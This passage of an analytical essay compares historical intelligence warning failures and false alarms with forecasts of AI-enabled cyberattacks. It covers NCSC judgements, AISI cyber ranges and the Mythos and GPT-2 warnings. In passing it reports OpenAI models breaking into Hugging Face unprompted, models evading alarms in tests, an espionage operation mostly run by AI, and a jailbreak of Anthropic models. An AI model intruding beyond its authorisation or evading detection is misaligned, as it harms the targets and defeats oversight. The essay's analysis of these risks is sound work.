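The same error can produce a false alarm. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that in 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programmes, given Saddam Hussein's record of deceiving and obstructing inspectors. Anyone who assumed this could take an inspection that found nothing as a sign that Iraq had hidden the weapons well. American forces later found no such programme.

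### October 2023

The Agranat Commission concluded that intelligence analysis needed more diverse views and more dissent. Military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Fifty years later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas broke through the barrier around Gaza and surprised Israel again.

Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan and code-named it Jericho Wall. According to Copple, officials dismissed the plan as "aspirational" more than a year before Hamas attacked. They assumed that the operation was too sophisticated for Hamas and that Hamas would not risk the Israeli response. Bergman and Goldman of *The New York Times* report in *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (2023) that an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised the analysis but considered the scenario imaginary.

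In 2023 Israeli intelligence dismissed a real rehearsal as fantasy because it assumed Hamas lacked the ability to carry out the attack, much as an exercise had made real preparations look harmless in 1973. Israel had a unit for dissent and at least one analyst who dissented, so a lack of dissent cannot fully explain the failure. However, armed groups write many plans that they never carry out, and nobody has published a count of those that Israel rightly ignored.

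### The Soviet bomb

A belief about Soviet resources misled American analysts about the timing of the first Soviet atomic test. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite a July 1948 memorandum from CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter to President Truman, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. The test on 29 August 1949 came about four years before the first date and ten months before the second. Missing the second date was the worse error, because the analysts had chosen it to allow for being wrong.

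American intelligence estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb hardly changed in three years. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA memorandum repeated the dates of mid-1950 and mid-1953. By then American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and Truman announced the explosion to the public three days after the memorandum.

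Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) describes how heavily American estimates depended on uranium. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had very little usable ore and might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. Analysts also tended to take the length of the American project and add time for the weakness of Soviet industry. Both assumptions were reasonable, but the Soviet Union seized uranium in occupied Germany, mined more in Eastern Europe, and copied an American bomb design supplied by spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who did not confess until January 1950.

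Evidence about uranium could also support either conclusion. Intensive Soviet mining of poor ore in East Germany would show an optimist how short of uranium Moscow was, and a pessimist how much it was about to have. (This illustrates the logic and is not a record of what any analyst wrote.)

### DeepSeek

In December 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its V3 model. It followed in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that it said outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that these models overturned a similar assumption in Washington, that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. Many people had also assumed that only companies with enormous computing budgets could build such models.

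The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, lists signs that had been public since 2023. Chinese media had run admiring profiles of DeepSeek that mentioned its large new office and its ambition to build artificial general intelligence. Its home city, Hangzhou, was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had published several articles about DeepSeek's work, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

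The office and the subsidies were weak signs, because many Chinese start-ups that never surprised anyone had something similar. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 was a much better sign. It put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The report was public a month before 27 January 2025, when investors panicked and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

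Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise at DeepSeek, as did many of the leading American AI developers, according to The Cipher Brief. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's V3 model was the real innovation, that Anthropic had noticed it in December, and that its cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. But Amodei was writing after the event, as a competitor and a supporter of restrictions on selling chips to China. People who followed Chinese companies closely seem to have been the least surprised, and expertise in AI alone was not enough to anticipate DeepSeek's progress.

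### Official views of AI and hacking

Specialists in AI and hacking also had a settled belief that an advanced attack needs a skilled person to direct it. This belief appears in NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, in which the agency judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027".

The British government's probability scale defines "unlikely" as a chance of about 25 to 35%, so readers who took the word to mean that no such attack would happen misread it. The NCSC also wrote that "Technical surprise is likely", which means a chance of 55 to 75% on the same scale.

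One fully automated attack would not refute the forecast, since events with a 30% chance happen often. Only a series of failed forecasts could do that. If ten independent events each have a 30% chance, the chance that six or more happen is less than 5%, so an agency that had called all ten "unlikely" would then need to explain its record. But the NCSC's next sentence, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop," gives no probability, so a single advanced attack without such a person would refute it.

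The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to write, concluded that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but "cannot yet execute them autonomously". One reason was that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. Another was that models in laboratory tests ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The report did not use a probability scale to express this conclusion.

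An experiment with people gave similar results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study on RAND's website, gave AI tools to half of its participants and none to the other half. In general, the tools made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed any of three whole attacks. This supports the cautious view, but only for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were out of date by the spring of 2026.

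The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence than the laboratory tests. Attackers seldom explain their methods, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that incident reports rarely show how much AI contributed. They also warn that tests can understate what a model can do, and that outsiders have reportedly got some models to do more than they did in tests before release.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Bengio and colleagues describe people stepping in only at critical decisions. Like the Egyptian exercise, the operation could be interpreted in two ways. Readers who believed that attacks need a skilled person could see it as another attack with people in charge, while readers who didn't could conclude that only the last 10 to 20% of the work remained to be automated.

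In March 2026 the NCSC published a blog post describing in more detail what models still could not do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes the post as a collaboration. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unsigned online summary of the post, models lost track during long operations and struggled to coordinate several processes at once. They were poor at reverse engineering, cryptography and writing malware, their results varied from run to run, and they set off alarms. No public model had finished AISI's 32-step range. But the post also said these weaknesses "aren't permanent barriers."

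Within weeks, Mythos Preview finished the range. By December, OpenAI's models were using cryptography to solve Zero Energy. Models may have kept setting off alarms for longer, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests of evasion. The post was right about the direction of progress, but it gave no date that could be proved wrong.

| Published judgement | What would refute it | Position in December 2026 |
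|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" | Too many "unlikely" events happening, over many forecasts | Open |
| NCSC, May 2025: skilled actors "will need to remain in the loop" | One advanced real attack that no skilled person directs | In doubt since the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026: AI "cannot yet" carry out attacks autonomously | Proof that a model could already do so in February | Not refuted |
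| NCSC, March 2026: no public model has finished the 32-step range | A public model that had finished it by then | Not refuted, but out of date within weeks |

The results on AISI's ranges do not refute any of the claims about real attacks. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, and AISI calls evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI’s real-world impact".

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is harder to explain away because OpenAI's models broke into a real company although nobody had told them to. A skilled attacker with the same models might therefore not need to direct them either, at least against some targets. This inference depends on whether the intrusion counts as "advanced", a word the NCSC did not define.

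Someone defending the NCSC's sentence could reply that no criminal was involved, that one of the models was unreleased, or that the damage was small. Each reply is fair, but if defenders make a new exception for every new case, no evidence can count against their belief, as with the concept of 1973. People who expect the worst can make the opposite mistake by treating every cyber range that a model solves as a real attack. Both sides' beliefs would be easier to check if they wrote down in advance which cases would change their minds.

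One of the NCSC's judgements from May 2025 has been borne out so far. It judged AI "highly likely" (80 to 90%) to increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new kinds of threat. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency has seen such a rise since September 2026, and that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. Still, this judgement is hard to disprove, because almost any attack can be described as an improved version of an old one.

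Unlike Zeira in 1973, the NCSC changed its assessment as evidence came in. In May 2025 it saw a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not keep up. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's more recent view that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical national infrastructure. The two forecasts cover different events, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how far the agency's view moved. In its post of 1 December 2026, quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

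### Why Betts thinks failure is inevitable

Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reform can eliminate failures like the one in 1973. The evidence before a crisis is usually ambiguous, and collecting more intelligence often adds to the ambiguity. Analysts who acknowledge this write hedged estimates, which let leaders keep believing what they already believed. Reforms also decay, because after some quiet years an organisation stops spending time and money on precautions that seem to achieve nothing.

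Betts also thought each remedy creates its own problems. If analysts always assume the worst, they will exhaust the budget and may provoke the enemy, and leaders will stop listening. If several agencies compete, a leader can choose the estimate that suits existing policy. When an official critic objects to everything, colleagues come to treat the objections as a ritual and ignore them. Betts accepted that better procedures could help a little, but concluded that governments need some "tolerance for disaster", meaning plans that still work when warning fails.

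One reply to the claim that failure is inevitable is that anyone who makes enough predictions will eventually get one badly wrong, so what matters to a government is how often this happens and how much harm it does. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart counted 23 occasions when the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the attacks of 11 September 2001, and blamed faults in how the agencies were organised. If she is right, reform could make a large difference in a particular case even though it cannot prevent every failure. However, her list, like all such lists, was made with hindsight, which weakens it as evidence.

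Betts's argument probably applies less strongly to the abilities of AI models than to the intentions of governments, because testers can measure those abilities directly, though this is an inference. Testing doesn't make clear what criminals will do with a model, and Betts's point that reforms decay applies equally to testing programmes.

### Do the remedies work?

Intelligence services teach their analysts structured analytic techniques, which are methods for questioning their own beliefs. The simplest is to appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against the group's view. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with such a critic than when they relied on one expert's advice. But in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers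 found that groups came up with more original ideas when a member really disagreed than when someone only played the part. The role-player tended to make the others think of more arguments for their original opinion.

The CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed a more elaborate technique, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst using it draws up a table with every plausible explanation along the top and every piece of evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits all the explanations doesn't help choose between them. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour.

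One question in March 2026 was whether attackers would still need a skilled person in 2027. The 80 to 90% automated operation fits either answer. So does the absence of reported autonomous attacks, because an attack could be autonomous without anyone finding out. The models' failure to finish AISI's range is better evidence that attackers would still need a skilled person, but the rapid rise in completed steps is better evidence that they wouldn't. The only two facts that help to choose between the answers therefore point in opposite directions, so the technique doesn't settle the question, though it does show how little the analyst knows.

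Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses are less encouraging than the theory. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that the technique made people less inclined to favour evidence for their first opinion, but only if they had no professional experience of analysis. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a problem with a known correct answer. The analysts trained in it skipped some of the steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

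Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found a similar result in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. Analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly worse than those of colleagues who used no particular method. Statistical correction helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

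These were short exercises with artificial problems, so they provide little evidence about how a team would do over months on a real one. Averaging also helps only with errors that differ from one analyst to the next. If nearly everyone shares a false belief, as in Israel in 1973, the average will contain it too.

The third remedy, listing key assumptions, is meant to expose shared beliefs. Experimenters have studied it much less, but the NCSC has provided a real example. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, stated that its two-year forecast assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and advised readers to keep that assumption under review.

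Stating the assumption is better practice than leaving it implicit, as the concept's users mostly did. But the NCSC defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. The reasoning models of late 2024 arrived within the two years and probably would not have met that definition, yet AISI dates its faster trend in hacking ability from them. So the assumption could remain true while the forecast that depended on it went out of date. A narrower assumption, such as "no model can complete a simulated attack that takes an expert 20 hours", would have been publicly disproved on a specific day in April 2026.

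## Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Analysts who take ambiguous evidence seriously will raise more alarms, many of them false. They may hesitate to warn for fear of the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Whether that fear justifies silence depends on how large the effect is and how much harm silence could do.

### From the laboratory to the storm shelter

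*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) reports the first long series of experiments on how false alarms affect belief in later warnings. Breznitz told volunteers that an electric shock was coming, called it off, and then announced another. The second announcement frightened them less. Breznitz named this loss of credibility the false alarm effect and found it fairly strong and reliable. Other experiments varied the probability of the threat and the pacing of the warnings, gave people a way to protect themselves, put them under time pressure, and tested whether explaining a false alarm restored belief in the next warning.

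Fear in a laboratory may not predict how people behave outside it, though. Someone may feel calmer at the second siren and still take shelter.

Tornado warnings allow a more realistic test, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms and the National Weather Service counts them. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas of the country between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But casualties are only indirect evidence that people had stopped taking shelter.

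Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. They estimated that a county false alarm rate ten percentage points higher lowered the odds that a person took any protective action by about 18%. Yet people were largely unaware of the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although over half of the warnings in most areas had been false. It is therefore unclear how false alarms could have changed their behaviour. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way, such as having weaker storms that give people less reason to take shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

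The largest of these surveys, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect among 4,162 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. However, the study's measure of false alarms was weak. For about 30% of respondents, every warning in their county over five years had been false, which suggests that some counties had only a few warnings.

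An experiment at the University of Washington, described by PreventionWeb, found that false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. Participants decided night after night whether to pay for salting a town's roads. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference, but participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it came with the probability of frost. In other laboratory studies, people who could check whether an alarm was genuine ignored far fewer alarms.

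People can also tire of accurate warnings. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) tracked mobile phone movements after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People sought shelter quickly, but the response weakened as the war went on, and changes in the quality of the alerts could not explain the decline. A warning service with no false alarms might therefore still lose some of its audience.

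The cry-wolf effect is probably real but moderate, and nothing in this research suggests that one false alarm destroys a warner's credibility. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023), warners lose credibility over time, when a high proportion of alarms for a hazard are false. Failing to warn also damages credibility. Lim and colleagues cite work by Ripberger and others in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the Weather Service.

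None of these studies involved company boards or security teams, which receive warnings months ahead, can take advice and often have to justify their spending. We don't know how strongly the effect applies to them.

### When a warning is worth giving

The threshold rule for signs of a jump applies to warnings in general. An alarm that costs *C* and averts a loss of *L* is worth raising when the probability of the danger, *p*, is above *C*/*L*. If *C* is 1 and *L* is 20, the threshold is 5%. Someone who follows this rule and warns of dangers just above the threshold will be right to raise each alarm, even though about 19 in 20 will be false.

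In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities are wrong. A single warning that comes to nothing is almost no evidence of that. If someone gives 20 warnings and the chance of each coming true really is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none will. That chance falls below 5% only after 59 warnings, and people will form an opinion of someone who warns about AI well before then.

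Loss of credibility can be added to the calculation. Let each false alarm cost an extra *K*, because people will be slower to respond next time. A warner now expects to pay *C* + (1 − *p*)*K*, and comparing this with the expected loss from silence, *pL*, gives

*p* > (*C* + *K*)/(*L* + *K*).

A *K* of 3 is a fairly large penalty, and it raises the threshold from 5% to about 17%. Responding to a real warning is worth 19 in this example (the loss of 20 averted, minus the precaution's cost of 1), so a *K* of 3 means that each false alarm cuts the chance of a response to a later real warning by about 16 percentage points. Even so, about five in six alarms at the new threshold will be false.

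If missing an event also damages the warner's credibility, the threshold becomes (*C* + *K*)/(*L* + *K* + *M*), where *M* is the size of that damage. When *M* is also 3, the threshold falls back slightly, to 15%. If a disastrous miss would ruin the warner's reputation and *M* is 20, it falls to 9%.

A cheaper precaution lowers the threshold much further. Suppose a partial measure costs 0.2 and averts half the loss, and a mild advisory that proves wrong barely damages the warner's credibility, so that *K* is only 0.3. The advisory is then worth issuing above a probability of about 5%. The full alarm would avert the other half of the loss, but it would add 0.8 to the cost of precautions and 2.7 to the possible loss of credibility, so it is worthwhile only above about 28%.

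| Probability of the event | If the only choice is a full alarm or silence | If an advisory is also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Silence | Silence |
| 5 to 17% | Silence | Advisory |
| 17 to 28% | Full alarm | Advisory |
| Above 28% | Full alarm | Full alarm |

A service with both levels warns earlier and raises fewer full alarms. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the first step takes few resources and provides much of the protection.

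The rule also assumes that whoever decides whether to warn considers the consequences for everyone. But a security agency doesn't pay for the overtime its warning causes. Officials who fear blame for a missed attack may warn too often, while an analyst who fears ridicule may warn too rarely.

### Israel in May 1973

According to a Hoover Institution essay, Wohlstetter explained Pearl Harbor partly by past false alarms, which had desensitised officials to warnings. The best-known case is Israel's mobilisation in the spring of 1973.

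Israel had received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira, the intelligence chief, thought war unlikely, but David Elazar, the chief of staff, raised the army's readiness, called up some reservists and brought forward the formation of new armoured units. The alert, known as Blue-White, lasted until August, and no attack came. When Egyptian and Syrian troops massed again that autumn, Zeira could point to the spring, when he had been right and Elazar's alert had been an expensive mistake.

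The May alarm's effect on the October response is easy to exaggerate. Elazar sent more tanks to the Golan Heights and on 5 October put the regular army on its highest alert. But he did not get approval to mobilise the reserves, the most expensive and disruptive of the available measures, until the next morning, hours before the attack. This fits the idea that lost credibility matters most for expensive, disruptive precautions. However, military intelligence's faith in "the concept" could explain the delay even if the May alarm had no effect.

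The May alarm may also not have been false. Sadat wrote in his memoir *In Search of Identity* (1978) that he had not intended to attack then and had staged preparations to deceive Israel. On that account, Egypt deliberately wore down Israel's willingness to respond. Sadat also repeated a remark attributed to Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, that Egypt had made him mobilise twice at a cost of ten million dollars each time. But Sadat had an obvious reason to present the whole year as a clever plan. Mohamed el-Gamasy, Egypt's wartime chief of operations, lists days in May in his memoirs among those his planners considered suitable for an attack. If Egypt seriously considered May and then postponed, the warning was sound when Israel received it. Israel's mobilisation may have contributed to the postponement, and if it did, Elazar lost credibility for a precaution that worked.

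A bluff, a postponement and a successful deterrent all look the same to the side that mobilised, so the outcome alone can't show which one occurred. The money spent was not entirely wasted, since Israel still had the new armoured units in October.

### Iraq in 2002

American intelligence agencies raised a different kind of false alarm in their October 2002 estimate, which judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. In 2005 an official American commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

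The claim about stockpiles was false. Precautions can prevent a predicted attack, but they can't explain the absence of weapons that supposedly already existed. The claim about the nuclear weapon is harder to judge because it was conditional. The inspectors concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep the ability to restart weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so earlier warnings, and the sanctions and inspections that followed them, may have averted part of the danger.

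The mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons made people less willing to believe later warnings. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, British intelligence judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. David Cameron, then prime minister, told Parliament that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and Parliament voted by 285 to 272 against the principle of military action. United Nations inspectors later confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin. Memories of Iraq also fed European doubts about American warnings over Ukraine in 2022.

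The vote is imperfect evidence of a cry-wolf effect. A member of Parliament could believe the claims about the chemical attack and still oppose another war in the Middle East. The Iraq estimate had also led to an invasion that did enormous harm, so people had far more to resent than the error itself. A false alarm that leads an organisation to install its security updates a month early should cause much less resentment.

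### GPT-2

AI's most famous supposed false alarm dates from February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the language model GPT-2. The company withheld the full model and released a much smaller one, citing concerns that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It called this decision an experiment. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, pointed out that even OpenAI did not claim to be sure the decision was right.

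OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several other researchers reproduced all or part of its work during 2019, and one announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI's policy. In November OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then other groups had published larger models.

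OpenAI gave no probability or date for harm from GPT-2 and predicted no particular event, although many people remember a warning of disaster that never came. We can't infer from the absence of misuse by November what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February, but the smaller versions were released without harm, which suggests that little would have happened. Some of the concern also had support. A partner institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI expected more misuse once models wrote more coherently.

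The precaution looks defensible under the threshold rule, because delaying one research model by nine months did little harm. OpenAI's publicity did more harm, because it raised *K* in the formula. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### Mythos and the charge of hype

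The GPT-2 warning hurt the credibility of a similar one seven years later. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, critics accused it of marketing through fear, and some compared the announcement to GPT-2's. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*, a law firm's account of the episode, records that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Masnick and Gellis (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, put the truth somewhere between great marketing hype and appropriate caution.

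The comparison with GPT-2 gave sceptics an argument, but governments still listened. Within days, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the NCSC were discussing the risk to banks, and the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly summoned the heads of large banks. If GPT-2 had caused a strong cry-wolf effect among officials, they would presumably have waited. It may have had more influence on the companies that did nothing, but nobody has measured that.

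Anthropic's announcement was easier to check than OpenAI's had been, because much of it concerned what the model could already do. Outsiders could not examine thousands of reported vulnerabilities that were still secret while software makers prepared fixes. But people who distrusted Anthropic could look at the results from AISI, which had run the same kinds of hacking test since 2023. Those results confirmed a real advance, though its size is disputed, and also showed the model's limits.

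### "Months", but how many?

The warnings of summer 2026 were mostly about the future, so they are harder to check. On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) said they expected frontier AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote.

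The Five Eyes agencies did not name an event, an end date or a probability, so readers supplied their own. CyberScoop, a trade news site, took the agencies to mean that advanced hacking ability would be broadly available to the public "within the year", which could mean by December 2026 or by June 2027. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) summarised the joint text with a milder claim from it, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. *Five Eyes Warns* (Planche, 2026) proposed a much stricter test, which would be met only if investigators confirmed that AI-written exploit code played a central part in an attack on critical infrastructure in one of the five countries.

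These readings could easily produce different verdicts. The December results on AISI's Zero Energy range surprised the people who had built it, which fits the prediction that models would exceed expectations. But those people were government testers and their partners, and the range is a simulated network, so the results don't show that the capability was publicly available or that anyone had used it to attack a power station. Planche, who edits a defence newsletter, calls the phrase "precise enough to be falsifiable but vague enough to escape accountability". It is that vague, but calling it falsifiable is generous, because "months" has no agreed upper limit.

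On 27 August more than 100 companies published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They predicted that "in the coming months" AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated", and described a "limited window" for strengthening defences without saying how long it was. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that organisations "now only have months to prepare", a firmer deadline than the signatories had set. If attacks have not overwhelmed hospitals by the spring, people may hold the companies to Axios' deadline.

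| Warning | Date given | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | None | Nothing specified |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The present | Tests of the model, and publication of the flaws it found |
| Five Eyes, June 2026 | "Months" | Nothing specified; readers disagree |
| Companies' letter, August 2026 | "The coming months" | A large rise in AI-enabled attacks, but from no stated baseline |

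Only the claims about Mythos Preview's existing abilities can be properly checked for accuracy. The companies' letter can be checked roughly, and the NCSC's report of a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September supports the direction of the letter's warning. None of the four warnings gave a probability, although the NCSC had given both probabilities and an end date for its forecasts a year earlier. Warners who give no date avoid being proved wrong, but they also can't build a record of correct warnings that would make the next one more believable.

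In the two summer warnings, the Five Eyes agencies asked much less of organisations than the companies did. Most of what the agencies recommended, such as faster security updates, stronger login checks and rehearsed plans for a breach, is useful even if their timetable is wrong, and they acknowledged that none of it was new. Replacing old systems, which they also recommended, can be expensive. The companies asked every organisation to treat defence as urgently as an incident that takes priority over everything except critical business operations. Keeping that up for months would take a lot of money and staff time, and an organisation that did so and saw no attack would have more reason to ignore the next letter.

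### Warners with something to sell

The signatories of the August letter included security vendors, banks and insurers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). The AI companies and security vendors that signed sell the kinds of tools that the letter urges organisations to adopt and governments to pay for. Banks have less to gain from exaggeration, since they would bear much of the cost of extra defences. But because all the signatories endorsed the same text, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent assessments would be. Planche notes that government agencies can also benefit from urgent warnings, which can help them win budgets and get organisations to follow advice they would otherwise ignore.

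A warning from someone who stands to gain from it may still be true, but it is weaker evidence, because that person might have given it even if the danger were not real. Suppose a danger has a 10% probability, and a company would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the company's warning raises the probability only to 14%. A warning from a tester with nothing to sell, who would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not, raises it to 31%.

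A warning deserves more belief when giving it hurts the warner. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview, which an open letter would not have put at risk. Scarcity can also be good publicity, though. A company that calls its own product dangerous also invites regulation. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newer models, and the company shut off access to them. Masnick and Gellis report that the immediate trigger was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), not an announcement by Anthropic. But a company that expects such treatment has a reason to keep quiet, so its decision to speak is a little more informative.

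How much the source's motives matter also depends on what the precaution costs. A precaution that costs a quarter of what it could save is worth taking only if the warning has more than a 25% chance of being right, so it is worth taking on the independent tester's warning (31%) but not on the company's (14%). The source's motives hardly matter for precautions cheap enough to take without any warning.

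## Which indicators would give the earliest useful notice?

Some precautions are cheap enough to take without any warning, but expensive ones require stronger evidence than an open letter from companies with products to sell. The expensive ones also take months to put in place, so the evidence has to arrive early. Warning analysts have traditionally used lists of indicators to get early evidence.

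### The lists of the Cold War

A government can keep a decision to attack secret, but it can hardly hide everything its army must do first, such as calling up reservists, moving fuel and ammunition forward and cancelling leave. Cold War analysts listed these steps in quiet times so that intelligence collectors knew what to look for and someone would notice a minor report that mattered. Cynthia Grabo distinguishes an indicator, a step an enemy may take before attacking, from an indication, which is evidence that the enemy is taking it. She says the entries on such lists come from logic and long historical precedent, knowledge of how a particular country's forces prepare for war, and lessons from its behaviour in recent crises. A list for AI hacking ability would have to rely mostly on logic, because the only history is two apparent jumps in one year.

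Grabo valued the lists but warned against judging a threat by counting entries. One general mobilisation may matter more than twenty minor items. An empty entry may mean either that the enemy has not taken the step or that nobody was in a position to see it.

The best-known abuse of warning indicators was Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, which the KGB began in 1981. Christopher Andrew and Oleg Gordievsky published some of its orders in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991). In 1983 Moscow told its officers in London to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings and to watch the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid. Officers who did not believe an attack was coming still reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Lit windows are common in years without a war, but nobody seems to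 have worked out how many were normal.

### Judging an indicator

A good indicator changes much more often before jumps than during steady progress. It must also change early enough for people to respond. With three months' notice, a hospital could install overdue security updates that take three weeks, but it could not finish replacing an old system if that takes six months. The indicator must be visible to somebody who can act on it or who will tell those who can. It should also be hard to manipulate, since companies, attackers and even testers may have reasons to make it rise or fall.

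These qualities tend to conflict. Indicators from early in a model's development give more notice but are less informative about hacking, while reports of real attacks are specific but arrive too late. The table lists the indicators from the earliest stage to the latest. Its ratings and the comparisons with April and December 2026 that follow it are inferences, since no published source ranks these indicators.

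| Indicator | Separates a jump from steady progress? | Notice | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Weakly | Months | The developer, unless it publishes | Developers can improve models in later training instead |
| General capability indices | Weakly | Little | Anyone | Developers can train towards the tests |
| Software time horizons | Weakly | Little | Anyone | Few tasks are long enough |
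| Partial progress on unsolved ranges | Fairly well | Months | Testers, and readers if testers publish | One hard step can hold a model up |
| Gains from larger token budgets | Fairly well, for hidden ability | Weeks to months | Testers | Results depend on the surrounding software |
| Use inside the developing company | Unclear | Months | The developer's staff | Staff overestimate their gains |
| Lag of open-weight models | Only for who gets the ability next | About 4 to 7 months | Anyone | An average may not hold after a jump |
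| Counts of disclosed flaws | Weakly | None | Anyone | More spending finds more flaws |
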